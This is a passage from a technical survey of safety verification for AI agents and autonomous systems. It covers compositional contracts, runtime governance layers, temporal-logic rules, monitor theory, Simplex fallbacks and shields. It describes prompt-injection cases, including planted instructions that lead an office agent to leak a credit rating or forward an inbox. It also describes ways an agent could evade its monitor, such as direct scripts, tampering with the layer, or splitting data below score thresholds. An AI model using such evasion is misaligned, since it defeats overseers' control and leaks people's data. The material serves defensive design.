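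The second study, on a drone that flies along a wall in wind, does use a baseline that simulates the whole system. The baseline completed 1,752 runs without a failure in eight hours, which gives a lower bound of 99.61% on the success rate at 99.9% confidence. The contract method completed 1,738 runs, also without a failure, and counted about 1,980 more sampled scenes as passes because proofs and sensor specifications covered them. The extra passes raised the bound to 99.81%.

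Vin and colleagues point out that these numbers hold for the simulated systems, and they leave the gap between simulation and reality to later work. They wrote the sensor models themselves, and the braking contract assumes that the car starts from rest and stays slow. A real manufacturer would have to know that the radar meets its specification on the road, because the method runs no tests in the cases the specifications cover.

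### Adding up failure rates

Suppose that when the office agent runs as a whole, its record component breaks its contract in at most 1% of runs and its email component in at most 0.5%. The chance that at least one of them does so is no more than the sum of the two, so

P(both contracts hold) ≥ 1 − 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.985.

If one component meets its contract in 99% of runs and another does so in 99.5%, any property that follows from the two contracts together holds in at least 98.5% of runs. This bound doesn't require the failures to be independent, which is useful for AI agents, where one language model may play several roles and make the same mistake in each. If the failures were independent, the exact figure would be 0.99 × 0.995 = 0.98505, so the bound is only 0.005 percentage points lower.

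The bound gets worse as components are added. With twenty components that each fail in at most 1% of runs, it drops to 80%. To show that all twenty contracts hold in at least 99% of runs, the company would have to show that each component fails in at most 0.05% of runs. For 95% confidence in the final statement, it would need about 12,000 clean runs of each component. About 300 clean runs of the complete agent would support the same statement.

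Dividing a system into components therefore doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed for statistical evidence. It helps when proofs cover some of the components, as in the two ScenicProver studies, or when a component takes far fewer resources to run than the whole agent. It also helps when results for one component still hold after others change. Zheng and colleagues argue that engineers need not verify the complete system again if a new component meets the old one's contract and keeps the meaning of its interface.

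### Rates measured on the wrong inputs

The 98.5% bound holds only if both failure rates apply within the composed system. But testers usually measure a component's failure rate in isolation, on inputs they chose. Suppose the email component fails on 20% of messages that quote a long earlier exchange and on 0.3% of all others. If 1% of the test messages contain such a quote, the testers will correctly report a failure rate of 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.3%, or about 0.5%. Now suppose the language model quotes a long earlier exchange with the customer in 40% of its replies. The component's failure rate is then 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 0.3%, or about 8.2%, and the bound for the whole system falls from 98.5% to 90.8%, even though no component has changed and every test result was accurate.

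Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, handle this dependence with conditional probabilities. Their example is a care robot that must visit three rooms. One layer checks its plan against the instructions and house rules, a second checks the plan against the current state of the building (one room may be closed for a clinical procedure), and a third controls the robot's movements. If Γ₁, Γ₂ and Γ₃ are the guarantees of the three layers, then

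P(all hold) = P(Γ₁) × P(Γ₂ | Γ₁) × P(Γ₃ | Γ₁, Γ₂).

The formula is exact, but to use it a tester has to measure how often the second layer works on plans that have passed the first, not on plans in general. Bensalem and colleagues list problems they have not solved, including how to estimate such rates from traces that are not independent and how to handle conditions that drift during use.

They also argue that no safe design can have fewer than three layers, because the information for each check becomes available at a different time. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because their proposition allows a single component to carry out all three checks internally and counts that as a hidden form of the three-stage structure.

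Engineers can also measure how far the new conditions depart from the old ones. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) estimate ranges for a vision system's error rates in one environment. They then compute β, the highest chance of failure for any error rates within those ranges. Using runs from a new environment, they calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that its error rates also lie within the ranges. This gives a nested guarantee that, with probability 1 − γ, the system behaves safely in at least a share 1 − β of runs. If the new environment is very different, γ rises, which shows engineers that the old proof gives little assurance there. In tests on two simple simulated systems, the method reliably distinguished familiar environments from shifted ones. It requires data from the new environment, which a company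 may not have before release.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses separate error rates for different operating conditions to bound the chance of an error for any sequence of those conditions. The bound covers changes in the mix of conditions, such as more driving at night, but not conditions nobody measured. It also assumes that perception errors depend only on the current condition and system state.

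### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, argues that checking components separately can fail even when every check is exact. The argument uses a simple model with a set of capabilities, such as searching for flights or reading a customer profile, and a set of rules. Some capabilities are forbidden. A rule (S, T) means that a system with all the capabilities in S also gains those in T.

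The closure of a set A, written cl(A), contains everything a system can reach if it starts with A. The computation starts with C₀ = A. Each round adds the results T of every rule whose conditions S all lie in the current set, and the computation ends when a round adds nothing new. A is safe if cl(A) contains no forbidden capability. In Spera's example of a travel agent, the starting set contains only the abilities to understand a request and to look up the user. The first round adds searches for flights, hotels and visa requirements, and after five rounds the closure contains all twelve capabilities in the example.

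The counterexample uses only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and a forbidden f, and the single rule that u₁ and u₂ together give f. One agent has the closure {u₁} and another has the closure {u₂}, so both are safe. If they work together, they start with {u₁, u₂}, and the rule expands the closure to {u₁, u₂, f}. For example, an agent that can read customer records and another that can post to a public website can together publish those records, though neither can do so alone.

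The proof is correct. Spera notes that the underlying phenomenon was already familiar from logic and from Petri nets, a mathematical model of concurrent processes, and that security researchers have for decades studied attacks that combine harmless permissions. Spera claims that the exact formulation for AI agents and the tools built on it are new. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent filing covers the paper's methods, so the author has a commercial interest in the closure check.

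To find out how common joint conditions are, Spera examined 900 task records from two public benchmarks for agents that use several tools. In 383 of them, or 42.6%, at least one step depended jointly on two or more others. The conditions were ordinary, such as needing both a price and a visa clearance before booking a flight. A record could count without involving anything forbidden, so the figure is not a rate of danger. For one of the benchmarks, an automatic rule identified the dependencies, and two people checked a sample of 50 records. The result suggests that a model in which each step depends on only one other would misdescribe a large share of agent tasks.

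The remedy is to compute the closure of the joint set before connecting the agents, which takes time roughly proportional to the size of the rule list. Spera also proposes listing all minimal unsafe sets in advance, meaning unsafe sets that become safe if any one member is removed, and claims that even recognising such a set is coNP-complete, which would make it intractable in general. That claim is wrong unless P ≠ NP, a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, is false. A minimal unsafe set can be recognised by computing the closure of the full set and then the closure with each member removed in turn, which the paper's own algorithm does quickly. The error does not affect the counterexample.

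### Contracts that cover the other components

Spera's theorem that safe parts can make an unsafe whole is consistent with the composition rule, which derives a safe whole from verified parts. Writing the counterexample as contracts shows why. The first agent's contract guarantees that it never reaches f, on the assumption that nothing in its surroundings supplies u₂. The second agent supplies u₂, so the assumption is false and the rule gives no proof that the pair is safe.

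Leaving out the assumption does not help, because the contract would then guarantee that the first agent never leads to f in any surroundings. That guarantee is false, since some surroundings contain u₂, so a sound verifier could not prove it. The theorem therefore undermines the common practice of approving each agent in isolation and then connecting them freely, but not contracts whose assumptions cover the other components.

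Spera raises two objections to this comparison. The first is that the failure occurs although no component breaks its guarantee. This is true, but contracts are meant to expose exactly such a case, in which an assumption fails while every guarantee holds. The second objection is stronger. A contract proof covers a fixed set of components and a stated property, whereas agents acquire new tools while in use. A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), translates the capability rules into Datalog, a simple database query language. Long-established methods can update the result of such a query after a small change without starting again, so the company could recheck the closure whenever an agent gets a new tool.

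The closure check is coarse, however. The office agent has to read customer records and send email to do its job. If the rules state that these two capabilities together allow a leak, the closure will always contain the leak and the check will always reject the agent. A contract can instead allow emails to leave the company as long as they contain no restricted field.

In some recent proposals, an agent's contracts include assumptions about the other components. *CONTINUITY* (2026) sets out conditions for a pipeline of agent components. An earlier component, or the trusted starting point, must establish every guarantee that a later one requires. Authority can grow only through a separate, authenticated grant, and data from an untrusted source stays marked as untrusted. These conditions apply to the connected pipeline, so they could catch some dangerous combinations that separate approvals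 miss. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) combines proofs about modules in steps, each with its own conditions. If a payment provider changes its access policy, engineers can trace which contracts relied on the old one.

These methods do not yet work for large groups of agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds no general framework for verifying arbitrary multi-agent systems from their parts, and describes contracts between agents with variable outputs as an open challenge.

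Contracts and closure also share the weakness that neither can detect a dangerous combination unless someone already knows it is dangerous. If nobody has listed web fetching as a way for data to leave the company, no rule or assumption will cover it. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) gives an idea of how incomplete such knowledge can be. Its method condenses an existing safety benchmark for agents into rules, protects an agent with those rules, and then looks for situations in which the agent still makes unsafe tool calls. Across three benchmarks and 12 environments, more than 20% of the unsafe patterns were missing from the benchmarks.

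### Safety in the context of use

Researchers in system safety, a field that grew out of the study of industrial and transport accidents, think there is a more fundamental problem than missing rules. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe safety as an emergent property. It depends on how parts, people and organisations interact, so nobody can determine it by examining the parts alone. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. On this view, a model's scores for accuracy, robustness or alignment describe only one component of a system. Good scores are necessary for the system to be safe, but they don't establish that it is.

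One example is a model that American healthcare providers used to select patients for extra care. Its developers used past healthcare costs as a measure of how ill patients were. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, the model underestimated Black patients' needs. A model that predicted costs perfectly would have done the same harm, so no test of the model against its specification could have revealed the problem.

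Kroll and colleagues also criticise multiplying small failure rates for separate components and then treating the resulting risk as negligible. Such rates often come from the component's manufacturer and apply only if somebody maintains the component properly. The ScenicProver studies relied heavily on assumed sensor specifications. A laser sensor with a dirty lens no longer meets its specification, and the 35% of conditions that the proof removed from testing would then be unchecked. The union bound avoids one mistake Kroll and colleagues have in mind, since it allows for failures that occur together, but it can't correct a wrong failure rate.

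Their account of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 shows how evidence about a component can mislead in a new setting. Under business pressure, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker aircraft was sufficient evidence for using it in the new airliner. The subsystem differed in important ways in the airliner, pilots did not learn of the differences, and fatal accidents followed. In the language of contracts, the tanker evidence rested on assumptions about the aircraft and its crew that were false for the airliner. Catching this at the time would have required someone to write down the assumptions and check them, even though the organisation had reasons not to.

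The objection shows a limit of contracts more than it counts against using them. A contract can include assumptions about people. The office agent's contract might state that a clerk reads every draft before it goes out, and the proof of the whole system would then be valid. But no component can establish what a clerk will do after approving four hundred harmless drafts in a row. The company can find out only by watching how its staff use the agent.

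## How a runtime layer decides on an action

Nobody could prove that the office agent's email component keeps restricted data inside the company, because the language model drops the labels on that data when it writes a reply. A runtime governance layer can partly solve this problem because it sits between the agent and all of its tools. It can record that the agent opened a customer's file and use that record when the agent later proposes an email.

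### One action on its way through the layer

Suppose the agent has opened a customer's record, fetched the supplier's page and now proposes an email. The email is still only a request that names a tool and its arguments, here the recipient and the text. The layer holds the request and gathers four inputs: the agent's identity, the trace so far, the proposed action, and the state of the wider organisation, such as which data other agents have opened. It evaluates the policies on these inputs. Then it allows the email, blocks it, asks a person or stops the run, and it logs the decision.

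Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) give a formal version of this process in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*. Each policy j is a function

πⱼ(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1],

where A is the agent's identity and registered details, P the trace so far, s* the proposed action and Σ the shared state of the organisation. The value is the probability that carrying out s* would violate policy j. The function has to be deterministic so that an auditor can reproduce every decision from the log. A company can still ask a language model for its opinion on an email, but that call then counts as a further step in the trace.

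To prevent leaks, Kaptein and colleagues suggest giving each data source a sensitivity level. When the agent proposes to send something outside, the policy returns the highest level the agent has accessed so far, divided by the top level of the scale. If customer records are at level 3 of 4, every outside email scores at least 0.75 once the agent has opened a customer record.

The layer combines the values of all policies into one score,

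v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ),

which is meant to be the probability that the action violates at least one policy. That is correct only if the violations are independent, which is unlikely when several policies react to the same outside email. The score also rises with the number of policies. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64, so the layer might block an action that no single policy would have blocked.

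The organisation chooses two thresholds. The layer allows an action that falls below the lower threshold. If the action falls between the two, the layer pauses the run and either sends the agent a hint or asks a person for approval. If it falls above the upper threshold, the layer blocks it and ends the task. Kaptein and colleagues want organisations to choose thresholds that maximise useful work while keeping the expected number of violations within a fixed budget. Maximising useful work matters because a layer could meet any violation budget by blocking everything.

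The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. It describes a product from Kyvvu, a company with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated. The product's scores are severity ratings, not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 0.7 doesn't yet mean that 70% of actions with that score are violations. People would have to label many traces to calibrate the scores.

Robots need checks during an action as well as before it, because conditions can change while a robot is moving. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layer that also monitors the robot during the action and can interrupt the action, return the robot to a safe state or hand control to a person. In the paper's simulations, methods that only checked actions beforehand detected none of the problems that arose later.

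### Why prompts and permissions are not enough

The simplest way to state the office rule is to write "never send restricted data outside the company" in the agent's instructions. This makes the model less likely to propose such an email, but doesn't block the email if the model proposes it anyway. An instruction planted in a web page also reaches the model as text and may override the company's. Kaptein and colleagues therefore don't count prompts as policies. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* reports that, with a weaker model, the rate at which a prompted agent correctly held back from forbidden tasks fell from 94% to 45%, while the rate with an external check stayed at 98%.

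Ordinary access control prevents an agent from sending email if it lacks permission to use the email tool. As a policy function, access control returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list of permitted actions and 1 if it is not. The result doesn't depend on the trace, the recipient or the text. The office agent needs permission both to read records and to send email, so access control either allows the leak or prevents the agent from doing its job.

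The usual products have this limit, but access control in general does not. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin et al., 2012) mentions access rules that depend on history as a standard example of what a monitor can enforce.

Human approval also needs a policy that specifies when to ask and what an approval permits. One of Kaptein and colleagues' example policies blocks external actions by high-risk agents unless an approval appears anywhere in the trace. Read literally, this policy means that a clerk who approves one email also approves every later email in that run. A safer version would limit the approval to one recipient and one text.

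### The office rule on two traces

In two example runs, the agent handles a complaint from a customer called Anna, whose record includes a credit rating. In the second run, the supplier's page contains a planted instruction.

- T₁: open Anna's record; fetch the supplier's page; email Anna, "Your parcel will arrive on Friday."
- T₂: open Anna's record; fetch the supplier's page; email a stranger, "Anna is a poor credit risk."

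A per-action rule checks only the proposed call. For example, it might block an email if the recipient is outside the company and the text contains "credit rating". Neither email contains those words, so the rule allows both, including the leak. A rule against all outside email would stop the leak but also the reply to Anna. Allowing emails only to known customers would stop this leak, but not an email that sends Anna's details to another customer.

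Temporal logic can refer to earlier steps. In the formula

φ₁ = G(open → G ¬send_out),

G again means "at every moment from now on" and ¬ means "not". Under this formula, once the agent has opened a customer record, it may never again send email outside. Schneider (2000) uses almost the same policy in *Enforceable Security Policies* and turns it into a machine with two states. The machine starts in "nothing opened" and moves to "opened" when the agent opens a record, after which it has no permitted move for an outside email. On both traces, the first step moves the machine to "opened", the page fetch leaves it there, and the machine blocks the email, which stops the leak but also the reply to Anna.

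The rule has to connect the recipient with the record:

φ₂ = ∀c G(open(c) → G(send_out → to(c))).

Once the agent has opened a customer's record, any outside email must go to that customer. On T₁, the layer stores the name Anna at the first step, compares it with the recipient at the third, and allows the email. On T₂, the comparison fails and the layer blocks the email.

| Rule | T₁: reply to Anna | T₂: leak to a stranger |
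|---|---|---|
| Block outside emails that contain "credit rating" | Allowed | Allowed |
| Block all outside emails | Blocked | Blocked |
| φ₁: no outside email after opening a record | Blocked | Blocked |
| φ₂: after opening a record, email only that customer | Allowed | Blocked |

φ₂ still allows the agent to tell Anna her own credit rating, which the company also regards as restricted. The company can run the text rule alongside it, since two monitors in sequence enforce both of their policies. A paraphrase of the rating in an email to Anna would get past both. If the agent opens the records of two customers in one run, φ₂ blocks every outside email, because no recipient is both customers. The company would have to start a new run for each complaint.

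Neither formula covers the leak through a web address that ends in an account number. If the company counts page fetches as sending, φ₂ blocks the supplier lookup in T₁ because the lookup comes after the record. The company could exempt a fixed list of supplier pages whose addresses the agent can't alter.

### What the rule languages can express

In *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or have the language model reconsider. The last option returns the decision to a model, so it guarantees less than the others.

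AgentSpec's conditions are Python functions that can receive the trace. A programmer could write φ₂ with the email as the trigger and a function that searches the trace for opened records. But the language has no operators for "before" or "after", so the part of the rule that depends on history would be in the Python code, where a compliance officer who reads only the rule wouldn't see it.

Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), keeps a list of permissions that can change during a run. Its rules allow or forbid a tool call depending on its arguments, and it blocks any call that no rule covers. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to their account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so a language model proposes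 adding the tools for this. It then narrows the Slack permission to the user's own account. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox, but sending email is not on the list, so Progent blocks the call.

The planted instruction might also fool the model that updates the list. Progent therefore compares the set of calls A(P) that the old policy allows with the set A(P′) that the new one would allow. An SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas about things like numbers and text, checks whether

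A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

An update that only removes permissions takes effect at once. Any other update needs approval, so without approval the set of allowed calls can only shrink.

This guarantee is weaker than φ₂. After the office agent opens Anna's record, the updating model could limit email to Anna's address, but nothing forces it to, because the solver checks only that an update adds no permissions. The guarantee also depends on who approves expansions. In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues assume a careless user who approves all of them, so any protection there comes from the model's choice of policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that policies written by hand are error-prone, and that Progent's protection is only as good as its policies.

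Temporal logics can express order, history and counts directly. ContrAgent, described in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, can require a policy check before any refund, forbid changes to a file after a money-laundering check, or allow at most two transfers. Each call in a violating trace may be legitimate by itself, so a rule that checks one call at a time can't detect the violation. ContrAgent translates every formula into a machine like Schneider's, adding counters and stored values where necessary. It could enforce φ₂ for a single customer by storing the customer's address and comparing the recipient with it.

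AgentLTL, by Elkoussy and Perez (2026), adds quantifiers such as the ∀c in φ₂, which range over values that appear in the trace. It can require that the agent eventually closes every file it opened, or that every name in the final answer appeared in an earlier tool result.

Some temporal rules can't be decided while the agent is running. "Every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation" is a liveness property, so no unfinished run violates it. AgentLTL checks such rules after the run. ContrAgent reminds the agent of open obligations at the end of the run and records a failure if the agent doesn't meet them. A rule that requires the confirmation to be the next action after the refund is easier to enforce, because the layer can refuse any other action.

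An expressive language doesn't guarantee strict enforcement. In one of AgentLTL's modes, the layer blocks a forbidden call and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it unchanged. That may be sensible for an agent that makes honest mistakes, but it would not stop one following a planted instruction.

An advantage of formal rules is that a program can check them for contradictions. If the office had both φ₁ and a rule that every refund requires a confirmation email to the customer, the agent could not issue a refund after opening a record without breaking one of the two. ContrAgent searches its library for such conflicts and reports the smallest sets of rules that can't all hold together.

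### From a written policy to a rule

Companies write their policies in ordinary language, so the policies have to be translated into formal rules. In ContrAgent, a language model turns a sentence into a formula with placeholders, and an ordinary program replaces the placeholders with predicates from a fixed list, such as "tool T is called". The system then translates the formula back into English for a person to review. Its developers used libraries that people had inspected, and they leave the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work.

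A small slip can make a rule useless. Suppose the translation of φ₁ loses its inner G:

G(open → ¬send_out).

This rule only forbids the agent from sending an email in the same step as it opens a record. Since each step is a single action, no run can violate the rule. Translated back into English, it might read "when the agent opens a record, it does not send an email outside", which a busy reviewer would probably approve. Checking T₂ against the rule would reveal the mistake.

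Wang and colleagues describe other kinds of errors in rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for AgentSpec. When asked to protect critical configuration files, the model tended to cover only the files in its examples. When told not to pour liquids where this would be unsafe, it banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Its speed limit for fog and rain applied only to the fast lane. Its rule for preventing collisions made a car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle was within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking.

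Some of these errors make the rule too narrow, which tests on harmful traces can reveal. Others make it too broad, which tests on harmless traces can reveal, so a company needs both kinds of test. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new policy in a mode that only logs its decisions before letting it block anything. They also suggest templates, such as "action X requires approval", for a compliance officer to fill in. Elkoussy and Perez avoid the translation step by writing constraints directly in terms of the tools and their arguments. This removes one source of error, but whoever writes the constraints still has to understand what the policy requires.

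Even a correct formula depends on the definitions of its predicates. Schneider points out that a ban on sending messages after reading a file works only if "send" includes every way to send a message, some of which may be hidden deep in the system.

### What a monitor can enforce in principle

Schneider also proved that a monitor limited to watching a program and halting it can enforce only safety properties, whatever language its rules are written in.

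A monitor that enforces a policy by halting executions observes one execution at a time, so the policy must be a condition on single executions. This rules out non-interference, which compares executions. If an execution violates the policy, the monitor has to halt it after some finite beginning. Because it can't observe what would come next, it halts every execution that begins the same way. If any of those were acceptable, the monitor would be wrong to stop it. Every continuation of that beginning must therefore violate the policy, which is the definition of a safety property.

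When a monitor can't enforce a policy exactly, it can still enforce a stricter safety property instead. For instance, the company could extend φ₁ to cover every way out of the office network. That would prevent most hidden flows of restricted data but also block a great many harmless messages.

A monitor can't enforce every safety property either. One example is the requirement that every complaint get an answer within two working days. A monitor can detect a missed deadline, but it can't prevent one by halting the agent, because time keeps passing. If the limit is fifty agent steps instead of two days, the monitor can enforce it by halting the agent, although the customer still gets no answer.

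When a call violates a policy, most runtime layers for AI agents refuse it, return an error message and let the agent try something else instead of halting the agent. This is more practical, but Schneider notes that giving a monitor this option as well as halting doesn't enlarge the set of policies it can enforce.

A monitor that can hold back actions and insert others can also enforce some rules that are not safety properties. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) consider the rule that a program that does anything must eventually write an audit entry. This is not a safety property because adding an entry can always repair a run that lacks one. Their monitor holds back all of the program's actions until the program writes the entry, then releases them in order. If the program never writes the entry, none of its actions takes effect.

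The method works for infinite renewal properties. An infinite execution satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. All safety properties belong to this class, as do some liveness properties and some properties that are neither. If every execution ends, every property belongs to the class, and the monitor can enforce any property that accepts the empty execution and that a program can check.

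Since an agent's runs normally end, this seems to let a layer enforce almost anything about a single run. But the monitor has to make it look to the agent as if the delayed actions have already happened. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email that the monitor can't hold back because the agent needs the answer before it can continue. The office layer could delay the final reply to Anna until the agent has written an audit entry, but it couldn't delay the fetch of the supplier's page, because the agent needs the delivery date to write the reply.

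### The conditions the layer needs

These results assume that every relevant action passes through the monitor, that the program can't alter the monitor, and that the monitor's information about the program is true. Each assumption can fail for an AI agent.

An agent that decides when to consult the layer can bypass it. Kaptein and colleagues therefore count only enforced checks as governance, meaning that no action can take effect without one. Checks are hardest to enforce on an agent that may run its own code. It could write a script that contacts the mail server directly, or one that makes a hundred requests while the layer records only the single step "run script". A sandbox that reports each system call as a separate step would help, but Kaptein and colleagues regard connecting it to the layer as an unsolved engineering problem. If the layer breaks down, it should block all actions,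 because an agent that continues without it is unsupervised.

Most layers also check only tool calls. If a planted instruction makes the office agent answer the clerk with false information, there is no tool call to block, and the clerk may act on that information. Shi and colleagues state that Progent cannot prevent such attacks.

Whether the agent can alter the layer depends on where the layer runs. AgentSpec hooks into the loop that runs the agent's steps. Progent can run as a library inside the agent's program or as a separate proxy server. If the agent can execute code, a separate server is probably easier to protect. Kaptein and colleagues also have the layer compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's definition with the registered one. Their policy does this at the start of a task, so it would miss a change the agent makes to itself during the task.

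The layer's view of the trace can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. ContrAgent relies on the agent's software to report events correctly. It finds data from untrusted sources by matching values, so it misses data that the model has rewritten. Information about other agents can also be out of date. Suppose a bank separates its advisory staff from its traders, and an agent that has just read about a confidential deal delegates a task to a trading agent. If the shared record updates too late, the layer allows the delegation.

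Kaptein and colleagues also assume that agents don't plan around the layer, which they consider reasonable for current agents but fragile. An agent that could see its own scores might send restricted information in small pieces, each scoring below the threshold. φ₂ is less vulnerable to this because it blocks any outside email to the wrong person, however harmless the text looks.

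## Shields and fallback controllers

When the runtime layer blocks an email, the office agent waits, usually without harm. A car travelling at 20 metres per second keeps moving if software blocks a steering command, so the software has to supply another command within a fraction of a second. Drones and power grids have the same problem. A safety layer for such a system needs an alternative action and a way to determine how long that action will still work.

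### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture has two controllers and a verified switch. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls the first the primary controller. This controller performs well but is unverified, and it may be a neural network or a human pilot. The backup controller is simple enough to verify and may do nothing except brake. In every cycle, the switch reads the vehicle's state and the primary controller's proposed command. It passes the command on if the backup could still keep the vehicle safe afterward. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

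The safety argument doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, so developers can retrain or replace it without repeating the proof.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones, and the switch relies on this distinction. A state is admissible if it satisfies all safety constraints at that moment. The recoverable set R contains admissible states from which the backup controller keeps every future state in R. A car heading for a wall one metre away at motorway speed is in an admissible state, because it has not hit anything yet, but not in a recoverable one. R depends on the backup controller, so weaker brakes make it smaller.

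### When the switch must act

Suppose a car is d metres from a wall and moving towards it at v metres per second, and the backup brakes at 5 m/s². The car needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, so its state is recoverable if

d ≥ v²/10.

At 20 m/s, that is 40 metres. But the switch can't wait until the car is 40 metres away, because it only checks at intervals. Suppose it checks every half second and the primary controller can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². Before the next check, the car could travel

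20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres

and reach 21 m/s, at which speed it needs 44.1 metres to stop. The switch must therefore act if the distance is below 54.35 metres. If it used the 40-metre limit, it would let a car at 41 metres carry on. Half a second later the car could be 30.75 metres from the wall at 21 m/s, and even with full braking it would hit the wall at about 11.6 m/s.

The figure of 54.35 metres allows for the worst command the primary controller could give. A switch that checks the actual command can often wait longer. If the primary controller commands a constant speed of 20 m/s, 50 metres is enough.

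The switch also needs a rule for handing control back. If it hands control back as soon as the danger condition clears, the system may switch back and forth near the boundary, which wears out equipment and alarms passengers. Many designs keep the backup active until a separate release condition holds. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) instead blends the two controllers' commands with changing weights. Blending is smoother, but a mix of braking and accelerating may not stop the car in time, so this approach needs its own safety argument.

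Some vehicles can't stop, so an aeroplane's backup controller might fly a safe circle, and a spacecraft's might enter a safe orbit. Engineers can prove that a small set of such states is safe, then have the onboard computer run a simulation to check whether the backup can reach that set from the current position. This avoids the often intractable task of computing in advance every state from which the backup could recover, but long simulations are more sensitive to noise and errors in the model. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), some designs use a stored safe manoeuvre if the check doesn't finish in time.

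### Auto GCAS: a fallback in service

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has flown on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. The pilot is the primary controller. Crashes in which a controllable aircraft flies into the ground account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The software predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path would enter the buffer, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The F-16 version has only this one manoeuvre, so engineers could verify it in advance and pilots know what to expect.

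In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, and Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) gives the same figures as a minimum, quoting the head of the company's Israeli arm, who announced that Israel's F-16s would also get the system. These manufacturer's counts of successes don't show how often the system failed to act or acted needlessly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of deaths from ground collisions, which is an estimate of its capability rather than its record in service.

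Preventing collisions was only the third priority in the design, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. To find out how late a recovery could start, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that a recovery starting with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not be a nuisance.

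The system is also designed to stay off if equipment it depends on has failed, because with wrong data about the aircraft's attitude it might pull down into the ground. This means one fault can disable both the pilot's instruments and the fallback, as happened to an F-16 in South Korea in May 2023. The jet had a partial power failure 11 seconds after take-off. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) describes how the aircraft lost its inertial navigation and Auto GCAS within 30 seconds. The pilot, who could not see the horizon in cloud, ejected at 710 feet.

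### Computing a shield

Unlike Simplex, which starts with a backup controller, a shield starts with a model of the environment. A program uses this model to compute the set of states from which the system can avoid a violation forever. The shield then removes or replaces any action that might take the system out of this set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) developed the method for agents that learn by trial and error. It treats safety as a game in which the system must stay in safe states whatever the environment does.

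Let W₀ be the set of all states that are not themselves violations. Each round keeps only the states from which the system has a safe move:

Wₖ₊₁ = {s in Wₖ : some action from s leads only to states in Wₖ}.

The computation ends when a round removes nothing. It always ends if the number of states is finite.

Consider a cleaning robot in a row of six cells, with a wall to the left of cell 1 and a stairwell in cell 6. On the flat floor of cells 1 to 3, the robot can go left, stay or go right, but after any of these it may slide one extra cell to the right. Cells 4 and 5 are a steep ramp, where it slides one cell to the right whatever it does.

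| Cell | W₀ | W₁ | W₂ | W₃ | Actions the shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in | in | in | in | left, stay, right |
| 2 | in | in | in | in | left, stay |
| 3 | in | in | in | in | left |
| 4 | in | in | out | out | none |
| 5 | in | out | out | out | none |
| 6 (stairwell) | out | out | out | out | none |

The first round removes cell 5, because every action there ends in the stairwell. The second removes cell 4, because every action there leads to cell 5. The third removes nothing, since from cell 3 the robot can go left and end up in cell 2 or, if it slides, back in cell 3. The shield forbids going right from cell 2, even though cell 3 is safe, because the robot might slide on to cell 4.

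A shield of this kind interferes as little as its model permits. It can also enforce temporal-logic rules, such as keeping a valve open for at least three seconds, if the state includes how long the valve has been open.

### Shields during and after training

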